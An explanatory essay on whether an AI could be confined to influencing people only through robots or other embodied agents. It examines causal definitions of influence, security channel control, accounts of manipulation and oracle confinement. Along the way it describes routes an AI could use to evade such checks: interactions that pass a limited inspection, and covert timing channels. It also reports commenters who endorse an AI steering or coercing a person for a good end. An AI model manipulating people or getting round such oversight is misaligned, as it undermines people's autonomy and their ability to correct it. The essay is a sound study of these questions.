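# Can an AI be limited to influencing people through embodied agents, and what counts as influence?

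## What the restriction would mean

The restriction would allow an artificial intelligence (AI) system to affect what people believe and decide only through agents that have bodies. AI systems can change what people think and do by many routes, such as answering a question in a chat window, sending an email, choosing which posts a person sees, speaking through a phone or moving a robot across a room. People who worry about this influence mostly try to limit its content or results, for example with rules against deception or significant harm, whereas this rule would limit the route. Nobody seems to have published a proposal for exactly this rule, and it is unclear whether anyone could define "influence" and "embodied" precisely enough to state it, let alone enforce it.

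The case for such a rule is that people can see, count and identify a body, which they can't do with a message. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which participants mistook text from OpenAI's GPT-4o for human writing 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation, and another in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases. Someone who meets a metal robot in a corridor is unlikely to mistake it for a person. A robot also costs money to build and can carry a number plate. It can be in only one place at a time, while a program can hold a million conversations at once with no outward sign.

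An AI could influence people through many routes other than bodies. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book about AI risk, mentions that an AI could pay people for help, blackmail them, trick them or just ask. It adds that a language model once caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist, without trying to. A rule that closes every route except bodies avoids the need to list the others, and any such list would always be out of date.

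### Robots, characters and hired people

*The Body That Speaks* (Gillespie and Corti, 2016) classifies talking agents by type of body (mechanical, virtual or human) and source of speech (a person or an AI). When an AI supplies the words, the agent is an autonomous robot, an on-screen character, or what Gillespie and Corti call an echoborg, a person who speaks an AI's words aloud. Each of these could count as an "embodied agent", and the restriction would mean something different for each.

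If only robots count, the rule stops an AI from reaching people through chatbots, email assistants and recommendation feeds, and leaves only machines that share a physical space with them. Even then, the line between robots and chatbots is unclear. *Exploring Embodied Multimodal Large Models* (2025), a survey of the field, counts self-driving cars as embodied agents and notes that they can increasingly hold conversations with passengers. A talking car is a robot by any ordinary standard, but it is also a chatbot that can move, as is a tablet on a motorised stand.

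If on-screen characters count too, the rule becomes very easy to satisfy. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta's research lab, defines embodied agents as systems with a visual, virtual or physical form. This definition includes an animated character on a phone but excludes agents that exist only on the web and have no visual form, such as a chatbot in a plain text window. The paper's examples of virtual embodied agents include the therapy chatbots Woebot and Wysa. A developer could comply by drawing a face next to the text box, which would barely change how many people an AI can reach at once. The paper also describes agents in smart glasses as "embodied by the user". In that case the body belongs to the person the AI is influencing, and the rule would let an AI talk into someone's ear all day.

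If a human acting for the AI counts as an embodied agent, the rule would have to exempt everyone the AI employs, however many people that is, because sending them instructions as text is itself influence without a body. An onlooker would also have little way of telling that these people were speaking for an AI. The psychologist Stanley Milgram trained people to repeat words that another person fed them through a hidden audio link, and Gillespie and Corti report that those who talked with them reliably failed to notice. An echoborg is a person who repeats an AI's words in the same way.

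### Influence as a difference

For this rule, influence should mean any difference that an AI's action makes to what a person believes, wants or does, compared with what would have happened if the AI had acted differently. This definition is deliberately broad, covering good advice as well as bad, and accidental effects as well as planned ones. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) start from a similarly broad category, changes to the behaviour and mental states of others, and include persuasion, nudging, manipulation and coercion in it.

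Measuring how much an AI influenced someone requires a baseline, which the word "otherwise" leaves unspecified. Carroll and colleagues, who ask when influence is harmful, consider the simplest baseline, the person's state before the AI acted, and find serious problems with it. People change anyway, and some changes are for the better, as when a news recommender keeps a reader informed. Carroll and colleagues also describe an alternative baseline, an estimate of how the person would have changed without a recommender. The choice of baseline can change the result considerably. If a robot on the doorstep raises someone's chance of voting from 0.5 to 0.8, its influence is 0.3 compared with no visit, but only 0.1 compared with a human canvasser who would have raised the chance to 0.7.

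A rule about routes can make this choice mostly unnecessary, because applying the rule only requires checking whether any two things the AI might do would lead to different results.

### The fixed-body condition

Split everything the AI does into two parts. Let *b* stand for the behaviour of the body: every movement the robot makes, every word it speaks and everything it hands over. Let *a* stand for all the rest, such as emails, posts and trades. Let *H* be the person's response, meaning beliefs, wants and actions together. The restriction then becomes a condition on probabilities:

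P(*H* | do(*a*), do(*b*)) is the same for every *a*, whatever *b* is.

In words: once the body's behaviour is fixed, nothing else the AI does makes any difference to the person.

The expression P(*H* | …) is the probability of each possible response, given what is written after the bar. The do( ) notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation and means that someone sets a variable from outside instead of observing it. If an AI emails only people who have already been looking at a product, they will buy more often than people who don't get the email, even if nobody opens it. If a coin toss decides who gets the email instead, the email caused any remaining difference. A robot responds to the people it talks to, so it helps to think of *b* as a branching script that specifies what the robot does for each thing the person might say.

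Now take a shop with a robot assistant by the door. The AI that runs the robot can also send customers one of two emails, and to keep the numbers simple *H* is just whether a customer buys a kettle. If the chance of a purchase is 0.3 whichever email the AI sends, the condition holds. If it is 0.3 with the first email and 0.4 with the second, the condition fails, and it fails by 0.1. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, calls this quantity the controlled direct effect: the change in an outcome when one cause changes and the things in between stay fixed. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) defines it as the gap between two averages, one for each setting of the cause, with the thing in between held at the same value both times. For the kettle, with the robot's behaviour fixed at *b*, the gap is

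P(buys | do(second email), do(*b*)) − P(buys | do(first email), do(*b*)),

or 0.4 − 0.3. The fixed-body condition requires this difference to be zero, and not just for kettles but for every part of the person's response.

It also has to be zero for every *b*, and Pearl has an example that shows why. A patient takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. Hold the aspirin at zero and the drug looks useless. Hold it at a normal dose and the drug works. Emails and robots can combine in the same way:

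| Robot's behaviour | Chance of purchase, first email | Chance of purchase, second email |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Mentions the kettle | 0.3 | 0.4 |

An inspector who tested only the silent robot would pass this AI. The second email has its effect later, when the robot mentions the kettle to someone who has already read about it.

The condition can also fail without changing the average. If the second email raises Anna's chance of buying from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers Ben's from 0.4 to 0.2, the average stays at 0.3 even though the AI has influenced both of them by email. So the condition should hold for each person. Nobody can check that directly, because once Anna has received one email, we can't observe how she would have responded to receiving only the other.

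The condition does not limit the amount of influence, because it compares numbers along each row of the table and not down a column. Suppose someone's chance of voting is 0.5 if the robot stays silent and 0.8 if it argues, whichever email the AI sends. Each row is constant, so the AI meets the condition even though it can raise the person's chance of voting by 0.3 by having the robot argue. In the kettle case, sending the second email breaks the rule, but having a robot read the same email aloud at the door does not, since the words are then part of *b*. The condition also lets the AI use everything it has learned about the customer to choose *b*. Anyone who wants the rule to limit how much an AI can influence people therefore has to assume that robots are in practice few, slow or unpersuasive, which a definition can't establish.

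### Noninterference and channel control

Computer security has an exact notion of "no influence" called noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined in *Security Policies and Security Models*. It means that nothing one party does changes what another party can observe. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, describes a test that compares two runs of a computer, one on a sequence of commands and the other on the same sequence with all of the first party's commands deleted. If the second party can tell the two runs apart for even one sequence, the first party has interfered.

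No AI worth building would satisfy noninterference toward the public. *Information Security as Strategic (In)effectivity* (2016) makes a related complaint, that noninterference is lost as soon as the second party detects any activity by the first, regardless of what the activity is or what anyone could do with the information. An AI would fail this test by giving someone a weather forecast or a correct sum. Carroll and colleagues mention a similar restriction for AI, which limits the system to actions that do not affect humans, as one way to remove its incentive to influence them. This would leave no available actions for a system whose job is to inform people.

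Rushby's main subject is much closer to the embodied restriction. The standard example is a controller that encrypts messages. Readable messages come in on a side called Red, and the encrypted messages go out to the network on a side called Black. A device called Crypto encrypts the text of each message. The headers have to stay readable so that the network can deliver the message, so they go around Crypto through a Bypass. Red is meant to influence Black, but the policy allows it to do so only through Crypto or the Bypass. Rushby calls this channel control and, following earlier work by Haigh and Young, makes it precise by letting an action in Red affect Black only if some action by Crypto or the Bypass comes in between. If Red is the AI, Crypto is the robot and Black is the public, this policy is the embodied restriction.

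The restriction also shares the channel policy's weak points. Rushby remarks that what Crypto and the Bypass must do is a separate problem. A controller with a broken Crypto that let everything through unencrypted would still satisfy the channel policy, much as the vote-shifting robot satisfies the fixed-body condition. An early way of checking such machines was to remove the permitted channels and prove that the remaining parts were isolated from one another, but Rushby recalls that this method had a subtle flaw. The equivalent for an AI would be to switch off the robots and check that no influence gets through by another route, and the kettle table shows one way this check could fail.

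Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) prove in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* that a system has interference, in the security sense, exactly when one party's inputs can have a causal effect, in Pearl's sense, on what the other party sees while the remaining inputs stay fixed. They also prove that someone who can only feed a system some inputs and watch some of its outputs can never establish with certainty that it has interference. A different system that gives those same outputs whatever anyone feeds it would have looked identical. A matching argument rules out certainty that interference is absent.

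An inspector's remaining option is to assign the two emails at random to a large number of people and compare their decisions. Telling 0.3 from 0.4 by the usual standard (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real gap) takes about 360 people per email. Telling 0.30 from 0.31 takes about 33,000, yet a gap that small could change many decisions if the AI writes to a whole country. Each trial also covers only one pair of emails and one script for the robot. Inspectors who can examine the software and control its permissions are in a better position, because they can look for the routes themselves and not just their effects.

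### Influences with no clear channel

Someone can list who may affect whom in a computer, and by what path, but the ways an AI operating freely in a society affects people are hard to list.

People react to knowing that the AI exists. A student may drop a language course after hearing that AI can translate, before any AI has communicated with them. The fixed-body condition misses this effect because it compares different values of *a*, and the AI exists under all of them. The effect is still a real influence, though perhaps the developers should be accountable for it.

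Silence is easier to fit in. Tschantz and colleagues count a "null message" among the things a channel can carry, and sending nothing can likewise be one of the values of *a*. A customer who expects a reply and gets none may act differently as a result. When OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, many users demanded it back, which surprised researchers at the company, according to If Anyone Builds It. OpenAI made that decision, not the model, but the reaction suggests how an AI's absence can affect people who are used to it. An AI that never had a text channel could not use silence in this way, so the restriction would probably work better if it applied from the first day of a deployment than if it were added later.

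An AI can also influence people through prices. Suppose it buys wheat on an exchange, the price of bread rises, and a shopper who sees the new price buys rice instead. Taken literally, the condition is violated because no robot was involved. Almost any work with consequences that an AI does without a body would violate it too, from approving loans to running a power grid. Strangely, the condition would let a robot hand a chemist a drug design on paper but would not let the AI email the same design.

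Influence also passes from one person to another. If a robot persuades Anna and Anna persuades Ben, the condition holds, because once the robot's behaviour is fixed, nothing else the AI does affects Ben. But Ben has seen no robot, so he has nothing to count or identify. If the AI emails Anna and Anna persuades Ben, the condition fails. In either case, someone who looked only at Ben's own dealings with the AI would find nothing. Tschantz and colleagues found the same problem in online advertising. Google might pass a fact about a user to an advertiser, who then changes an instruction to Google, and the user sees a different advertisement. There can be interference in the combined system of Google and the advertiser even when there is none in Google alone, so the result depends on what the inspector includes in the system.

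### Persuasion and its neighbours

One possible fix is to narrow the rule from all influence to influence directed at people. This would exclude the wheat-buying AI, which was not trying to get anyone to eat rice. Directed influence is usually called persuasion, though there are several related concepts. In the table's examples, a robot is trying to get a voter to back a particular candidate.

| Kind of influence | Definition | What the robot might do |
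|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour, by fair means or unfair | Argue for the candidate, honestly or not |
| Rational persuasion | Persuasion by reasons and evidence that the person can examine and reject | Read out both candidates' voting records |
| Manipulation | Influence that gets round or weakens a person's reasoning | Invent a scandal about the rival |
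| Coercion | Influence that works by removing or penalising a person's options | Block the door until the voter promises |
| Nudging | Influence that rearranges how options appear without removing any | Put the candidate's leaflet on top of the pile |

These definitions fairly closely follow *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The paper treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion and deception as one kind of manipulation, with coercion and nudging as separate categories. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* defines coercion more narrowly, as the use of force or threats to control what a person does. The idea of a nudge comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes the case of a cafeteria manager who puts the healthier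 food at eye level.

Manipulation has the least settled definition. Philosophers variously explain it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed et al., 2024) treats the line between manipulation and rational persuasion as important in theory but hard to maintain in practice, because many conversations contain both.

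A rule against persuasion without a body would not cover the wheat trade or the student who dropped a language course. But whoever enforced it would need a way to tell what an AI's actions are directed at, which the causal condition does not require. The rule would also still permit a robot to do everything in the table's last column, including blocking the door.

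## Petrov's breakfast and the definition of manipulation

A rule against directed influence depends on knowing what an AI's action is directed at. A thought experiment about a Soviet officer's breakfast shows how hard this can be to determine. On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov saw early-warning satellites report five nuclear missiles heading for the Soviet Union. Soviet policy was to launch on warning, so passing on the report could easily have started a nuclear war. Petrov disobeyed orders by not passing it on.

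*Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, a post on the forum LessWrong by AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, adds a hypothetical breakfast to Petrov's story. Armstrong developed the post's central idea with Rebecca Gorman. Suppose Petrov ate porridge that morning, and would have decided differently if he had eaten eggs. A butler AI that knows this will influence his decision whatever it serves, and even if it serves nothing, because hunger would also affect the decision.

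### Six versions of the same morning

Armstrong compares six versions of the incident:

| Version | What happens | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Petrov keeps the report to himself | Nothing |
| Ongoing | Petrov has not decided yet | The time |
| Unknown outcome | Petrov has decided, but we don't know what | Our knowledge of the decision |
| Known cause | We know that eggs would have changed the decision | Our knowledge of its cause |
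| Planned breakfast | Someone served porridge in order to determine the decision | Another agent's purpose |
| Hostage | A man with a gun forces Petrov not to pass on the report | Petrov's options |

Petrov's freedom shouldn't depend on how much other people know about the outcome, or on whether his decision is in the past or the future. If he is free during the incident, we should say afterwards that he was free.

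It is more troubling to learn that porridge determined Petrov's decision than to accept that decisions have causes, even though knowing this changes nothing about his morning. It is worse still if someone planned the breakfast, though the porridge and the decision are the same. Something always determines what a person eats. Armstrong notes that even if Petrov picked the porridge himself, he picked it from what was available.

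The gunman leaves Petrov with as much free will as ever in the philosophical sense, since Petrov can still choose to pass on the report and die. Yet something has obviously gone wrong, and it lies outside his mind. Armstrong therefore asks how an AI could avoid manipulation (the planned breakfast) and coercion (the gunman), rather than whether it can guarantee free will.

Many people share the reaction to the planned breakfast. *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* (2011) describes a standard philosophical case in which a manipulator secretly shapes a victim's mental states so that the victim willingly does what the manipulator wanted. The paper reports that many philosophers have a strong intuition that the victim is not free, or is much less free. But a bowl of porridge that Petrov got by chance would have shaped his mental states in the same way, and few people would say that luck had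 taken away his freedom, so the intuition seems to be about the planner. A commenter on Armstrong's post made a similar suggestion that once someone else picks the breakfast for its effect, the cook replaces Petrov as the protagonist of the story.

### Knowing the effect without aiming at it

Armstrong thinks coercion is easier to define and avoid than manipulation, because people usually notice when their options narrow. If they don't notice, Armstrong counts the narrowing as manipulation.

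A butler that serves Petrov eggs without knowing how they will affect his decision isn't manipulating him. Armstrong holds that knowing the effect can't by itself turn the same breakfast into manipulation, and that it would be foolish to protect people by keeping an AI ignorant. A capable AI will therefore often know what someone is going to decide, know how to change that decision, and have no available action that doesn't affect it. The only thing left to restrict is the AI's reason for acting. It may know how each breakfast would affect Petrov's decision, but it should not choose the breakfast for the sake of that effect. Armstrong calls this a form of indifference and leaves the exact definition open.

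One way to make it exact is to have the butler compare breakfasts as if Petrov's decision would be the same after either. Suppose the butler gives eggs 7 points and porridge 6, because Petrov slightly prefers eggs, and gives 100 points to his keeping the report to himself. The chance of that is 0.9 after porridge and 0.2 after eggs. An ordinary butler adds everything up:

porridge: 6 + 0.9 × 100 = 96
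eggs: 7 + 0.2 × 100 = 27

It serves porridge to steer Petrov. An indifferent butler puts the same chance *p* into both sums, so it compares 6 + 100*p* with 7 + 100*p*. Eggs score one point higher whatever *p* is, so the butler serves them, knowing that this makes a nuclear war much more likely.

The choice of breakfast makes a difference of 0.7 to Petrov's decision in both cases. Indifference takes away a motive for influencing him and leaves the influence as large as it was. (Researchers have built training methods on the same idea.)

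A commenter disputed the premise that knowing an act's consequences changes nothing. They argued that if you hand a child something that looks like a water gun but fires a chemical round, you are responsible for any deaths, even though the child freely pulls the trigger. The better you can foresee a death, the closer your act is to murder rather than negligence. By the same reasoning, anyone who serves eggs while believing that doing so will lead to a launch is to blame for the launch.

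This seems right about blame, since a human cook who knowingly risked a war because eggs taste slightly better would be a monster. But it would be odd to say the cook *manipulated* Petrov, since the cook wasn't trying to get him to do anything. The example is a better argument that we want a butler to do more than avoid manipulation. Armstrong agreed in the discussion that saving the world is a clear case where influence is good.

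Indifference can also fail. *Heroin model AI manipulates unmanipulatable reward*, another of Armstrong's posts, considers an AI that treats a person's preferences as a historical fact it can't change. If the AI has the wrong model of those preferences, it can behave exactly as if it were changing them into something easier to satisfy. This problem gets worse as the AI gets better at predicting what the person will do. An indifferent butler would therefore need to correctly identify what it is supposed to be indifferent to. With Petrov that is a single yes-or-no decision, but a person's preferences are much harder to separate from everything else about them.

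The embodied restriction draws a different line. Suppose the AI has a robot in Petrov's kitchen and can also email the canteen:

| What the AI does | To change Petrov's decision | Because Petrov likes porridge |
|---|---|---|
| Has its robot serve porridge | The restriction allows it, indifference forbids it | Both allow it |
| Emails the canteen to order porridge | Both forbid it | The restriction forbids it, indifference allows it |

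Armstrong's butler is most naturally a robot, which means that the example people find most disturbing is one that the embodied restriction would permit.

### The blue shoes

Another commenter doubted that anyone could eliminate manipulation in a broad sense, since anything an AI does while in contact with a person affects that person. Someone has to choose which changes in the person's behaviour matter, and this may be as hard as specifying human values.

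A reply offered a test for manipulation. If you ask an AI to help you choose shoes, and you would have ended up with blue ones whatever you had wanted to begin with, the AI is probably manipulating you. An assistant that isn't manipulating you would tell you more about the shoes and let your purchase depend on your preferences. If *C*(*θ*) is what a customer with preferences *θ* buys, the warning sign is that *C*(*θ*) is blue for every *θ*.

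The test varies the person and holds the AI's way of behaving fixed, while the definition of influence as a difference does the opposite, so the two can give completely different results. A knowledgeable, honest assistant may greatly influence customers by changing what most of them buy, yet a customer who wants running shoes and one who wants sandals still leave with different pairs.

Someone in the thread asked how to distinguish manipulation from the effects of the truth. A shop assistant might tell every customer that only blue shoes are in stock, and this might be true. A smoke alarm raises the same problem, since it gets everybody out of the building whatever they had planned. The test can also miss manipulation. An assistant that talks every customer into the most expensive pair in their favourite colour would pass, because people who like red would buy red and people who like green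 would buy green. The test has to compare the right preferences (price as well as colour, in this case), so we still have to decide which changes matter.

The test is also open to manipulation. Applying it requires you to imagine what you would have bought if you had wanted something else, and an AI that can influence your purchases may be able to influence your imagination too. You might come to feel that you had always wanted blue shoes. The commenter who raised this doubted that people can detect manipulation cleanly outside ordinary human norms, and suspected that an AI could also shift those norms. The shoe test's inventor replied that it was only a current best way of thinking about manipulation, not a definition that would survive an arbitrarily powerful attempt to get around it.

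That's a fair answer in a discussion, but a rule for very capable AIs would need the stronger kind of definition. An outside tester could do somewhat better than the customer by writing down a range of preferences in advance, giving them to simulated customers and letting the AI talk to each one. The AI couldn't alter the record of what each customer originally wanted, but it might treat simulated customers differently from real ones.

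The result of the shoe test is the same for a robot shop assistant as for a chatbot if both send everyone home with blue shoes. A robot could raise its score physically, for example by standing in front of the red shoes.

### Telling Petrov, and steering that people want

In another reply to Armstrong, a commenter proposed disclosure instead of indifference. The butler could take its effect on Petrov into account as long as it told him how breakfast would affect his later choices. Petrov could then resist the effect if he didn't endorse it. The commenter accepted that this has limits when the AI is much more intelligent than the person, because some explanations will be too complicated to follow. The explanation would also influence Petrov, and the AI would choose how to word it.

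Disclosure still seems better than silence, but under the embodied restriction only the robot could give it, because a written warning that helps someone resist influence also influences them through text.

Other commenters saw nothing wrong with the planned breakfast. One thought it was what a well-designed AI *should* do, and that even taking Petrov hostage would be right if there were no better way to save people's lives. Another pointed out that we pay psychotherapists, fitness instructors and teachers to change us, and asked why an AI shouldn't fill these roles. Armstrong replied that some people value a certain amount of non-manipulation for its own sake, and that some safety ideas depend on it. One of these is corrigibility, the property of letting people correct or switch off an AI, which is of little use if the AI can talk everyone out of doing so.

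A commenter first defined non-manipulation as preserving people's ability to get what they want, but noticed that this would let an AI manipulate people into having what they want. Some people object to nudges even when they benefit from them. The commenter instead proposed preserving people's ability to make choices that come mainly from causes inside them. This would rule out the planned porridge, but it depends heavily on what "mainly" means.

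Another version of the story is a problem for indifference. Petrov now believes that he is a nihilist who wants as many people as possible to die. A clairvoyant suspects that he is wrong about his own values and has an open-ended conversation with him under agreed rules, which allow questions about how he feels about hypothetical situations but forbid shaming him with insults. The clairvoyant wants to make sure that Petrov won't pass on the report, and succeeds while keeping to the rules. Indifference forbids deliberately steering him towards a chosen result like this, yet the conversation seems quite respectful. Whether it is acceptable depends on how the clairvoyant steers him, which Armstrong's condition doesn't cover.

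### Hidden influence, faulty mental states and pressure

Philosophers have mostly looked for what is wrong with manipulation in the means used. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, as quoted by Carroll and colleagues, define manipulating someone as intentionally and covertly influencing their decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. A video service could do this by drawing a viewer into a very long series. After ten episodes, people tend to carry on because of the time they have already spent, even if they have stopped enjoying it, and few of them realise that anything is exploiting this habit. The planned breakfast also fits the definition if it is a weakness for a decision to depend on porridge.

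Emotional blackmail doesn't fit this definition. Someone who says "if you go out tonight I'll be miserable, and it will be your fault" is hiding nothing, and the listener may see what is happening and give in anyway. Another philosopher, Michael Klenk, draws on cases like this to object that manipulation need not be covert. Klenk thinks manipulators share a kind of carelessness, in that they want to influence someone but don't care whether their method helps that person see good reasons for acting. On this view the blackmailer is a manipulator, and so is the planner who serves the porridge. The indifferent butler probably isn't, since it wasn't trying to change Petrov's decision. Klenk's account has trouble with a friend who shouts "duck!" without thinking about whether the shout conveys a reason. The shout presumably does convey one, but then whether the friend counts as a manipulator depends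 on how much of a reason a method has to convey.

A robot body matters somewhat to the hidden-influence account. Carroll and colleagues list several things people can be unaware of about an AI: how it makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or that it is operating at all. They say it isn't clear which of these should count. A body shows people only that the AI is operating. Petrov can see the robot put down the bowl, but he still has no idea why it contains porridge. For Klenk, the body makes no difference, because a robot can be just as careless as a chatbot about whether it gives people reasons.

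Robert Noggle, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on manipulation, has defended a different account, in which a manipulator tries to give someone a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, a misplaced emotion or attention to the wrong thing. Lying is the obvious method, but true statements can also work. If I don't want you to board a plane, I can make you far more frightened than the risk justifies by telling you about recent crashes that really happened.

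*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, reports the complaint that treating manipulation as trickery leaves out charm, peer pressure and emotional blackmail. For example, a teenager who starts smoking because his friends would otherwise drop him may be right about what they would do, and so not have been tricked. Accounts that treat manipulation as pressure leave out trickery instead.

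Kenton and colleagues respond by combining the two. Under their definition, a language agent manipulates a person if the person's response benefits the agent and at least one of these conditions holds: the response bypassed the person's rational deliberation, the person has adopted a faulty mental state, or the person faces a penalty from the agent for refusing. The definition doesn't require intent, which is convenient when applying it to AI, because Noggle judges whether a mental state is faulty by the manipulator's own standards, and it is hard to say what those are for a language model.

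The drawback is that the definition covers a lot. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too broad, and that pictures of the damage smoking does would count as manipulation, even though they needn't hurt anyone who sees them. Such pictures give most smokers no new information and work on feelings more than on reasoning, but many people would still hesitate to put them in the same category as a scam.

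True stories about plane crashes frighten a traveller through the same faulty process whether a chatbot types them or a robot tells them at the departure gate. But embodiment matters for the clause about costs, because a chatbot can threaten to stop being friendly, and a robot can also refuse to hand over the car keys. Under a definition that includes pressure, robots may therefore manipulate people more than chatbots do, which is the opposite of what someone proposing the embodied restriction would hope.

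### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues don't settle on a definition. They describe four features that one could include and find problems with each.

An AI has an *incentive* to influence someone if doing so raises the reward it gets in training. An incentive isn't enough for manipulation, because the AI may never learn to act on it. It isn't necessary either, because language models can pick up manipulative habits by imitating human writing, and even a system with random settings could manipulate someone by a very unlikely accident. Carroll and colleagues still expect much of the manipulation that AIs learn in practice to come from incentives, so removing them would help however manipulation is defined.

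A body could also make the most difference here. According to Carroll and colleagues, a system that can influence people easily will often have an incentive to do so, while one whose outputs barely affect people probably won't. If the only way to change a customer's mind is to send a robot across town, changing it may not be worth the trouble. But that extra effort disappears once the robot is there for another reason. For example, the butler is already in the kitchen, where making porridge takes no more effort than making eggs.

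*Intent* separates AIs that influence people by accident from those that do so reliably. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They also discuss a more exact proposal by co-author Hal Ashton, under which an AI intends a result if it had alternative actions, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. The ordinary butler meets all four conditions when it serves porridge to keep Petrov quiet. The indifferent butler foresees that eggs will probably lead him to pass on the report, but it doesn't benefit if he does, so it doesn't intend that result. Ashton therefore draws the line in about the same place as Armstrong.

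They are hard to check because an inspector would need to know what the AI is trying to achieve and what it expects to happen, and language models don't store either in a form that anyone can simply read off. But a definition that leaves out intent seems too loose. An AI that tries actions at random while learning might do something covert and harmful once, by accident, and never repeat it, and the definition would count that as manipulation. Both problems arise whether or not the AI has a body, since a robot's plan is as hard to inspect as a chatbot's.

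Carroll and colleagues think *covertness* is probably necessary for manipulation. On their view, someone who knows they are being influenced is being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. They could therefore answer Klenk by saying that the emotional blackmailer is coercing people, not manipulating them. But "coercion" is a strong word for making someone feel guilty about going out.

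Covertness is also difficult to measure. The simplest method is to ask people whether they know what a system is doing, but they can be wrong. Asking whether an AI changed their behaviour may also prompt them to say yes. Even the system's designers may not understand the strategies it has learned.

*Harm* is the feature that most people care about, but an action can easily have the other features without it. Changing the default on an organ donor form can greatly increase registrations, because switching from the default takes effort. This saves lives, whether or not it is manipulation. Richens and colleagues count an action as harming someone if that person would have been better off overall without it. By that test, the planner who served Petrov porridge did no harm, since nearly everyone, including Petrov, was better off without a nuclear war. So someone who objects to the planned breakfast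 must either think that steering a person is a harm in itself or object for a reason other than harm.

Some researchers avoid arguments about harm by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues reply with the counterexample of a program that chooses the order of maths exercises, whose whole purpose is to change what students believe. A student can also ask for this influence, just as someone can ask a recommendation feed to get them interested in mathematics. This holds whether the exercises come from a screen or a robot tutor.

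### Decisions in a world without superintelligence

All of these accounts concern what is wrong with an act of influence. Vladimir Nesov instead starts from the person and asks what would make a decision someone's own in a world with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do* (2024) and *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* (2025), both on LessWrong, argue that such an AI doesn't make human decisions unnecessary, any more than the laws of physics do. Something can predict your actions, or even carry them out for you, without taking away your influence over them.

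Nesov compares a person to a computer program. The code determines what the program does with every possible input, and a computer that does anything else isn't running that program. People are more complicated, because their experiences change them and the same person could turn out very differently. Nesov therefore considers every life story a person could have had, under every possible set of influences. Each story depends on the influences in it, but the whole collection doesn't depend on what actually happens to the person, because it already includes every possibility.

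Some of these stories have to be excluded, because if something rewrites a person's brain, the decisions that follow aren't theirs. Nesov would keep stories that contain no superintelligent AIs or supremely skilled swindlers, or in which the person's thinking improves mildly and in harmless ways. The person's decisions in the remaining stories, taken together, are the standard for their legitimate decisions. Since a superintelligence isn't in these stories, it can't corrupt the decisions. It also can't help with them, unless the person asks for help within a story where that is possible.

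Petrov's case shows how much this leaves open. Even without the histories that contain a scheming butler, there are some in which he happens to eat eggs and others in which he happens to eat porridge. He decides differently in the two groups, so the histories don't give a single answer. Nesov says that the person's own decisions within the histories should mostly settle how to combine them. Perhaps Petrov, given time to think, would usually say that breakfast shouldn't decide whether there is a nuclear war. His legitimate decision would then be the one he would make after discounting the effect of the porridge. That result is attractive, but nobody could check it by experiment, and the superintelligence might be the only one able to work out what the histories contain.

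Commenters on the 2024 post objected that an AI which controls the circumstances of a choice controls the choice. One argued that if you put a kettle on a gas stove, you are clearly boiling the water, even though you don't direct the heat through each part of it. Another imagined a superintelligence that wants to help someone find a spouse. Instead of giving advice, it might hack a self-driving taxi to bump into the person's car when the person and the taxi's passenger are both ready to meet someone. The commenter thought this was a fancier version of a friend seating two people together at dinner. If self-driving cars count as robots, restricting the AI to influence through embodied agents would still allow this.

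Nesov answers that if an AI manipulates you strongly enough, you are no longer there to make the decision, and what happens next shows nothing about what you would decide. One commenter asked what is no longer there, since a cult member who repeats everything the leader says has still chosen to obey and could stop. Nesov accepts that the argument needs an account of what it means for a person to stay intact while dealing with outside influences. Such an account would be very close to the definition of manipulation that everyone else was looking for. Leaving superintelligence out of the histories altogether makes this easier, because nobody has to judge its influences one at a time, but manipulation by ordinary human swindlers is still a matter of degree.

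Under this proposal, a history in which a superintelligence speaks through a robot is no more legitimate than one in which it sends text, so the proposal does not support a rule that treats the two differently.

A commenter on the 2025 post thought Nesov had missed the more likely danger, that people might lose their free will by deferring to AI and never developing skills of their own. For example, controlling short-term urges is partly a skill, and someone who always lets an AI do it may never learn. This can happen without anyone deceiving or pressuring them. Nesov replied that the post was answering a different claim, that people naturally become unnecessary for making their own decisions in a world that keeps them around. The hypothetical histories address that claim, since the people in them can still learn to decide for themselves. They don't stop the actual person from losing the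 ability. Neither would a rule limiting AI to influencing people through embodied agents, because someone can also leave every decision to a robot butler.

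## AIs confined to answering questions

The oldest restriction on an AI's channels gives it no body and lets it only answer questions, the reverse of limiting it to embodied agents. Researchers call such an AI an oracle. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) notes that an oracle can affect the world only through the person using it. An oracle is a good test of whether a rule about channels can work, because there is one permitted channel to watch and one person at the other end.

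Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked an earlier and more general question, which was how to run an untrusted program so that it can't pass information to anyone except its caller. Even without access to files or messages, the program might use a covert channel, one not intended to carry information. For example, it could work hard to signal a 1 and idle to signal a 0, while another program detects the changes in the machine's speed. Where closing such a channel would be impractical, Lampson suggested limiting how much information it could carry.

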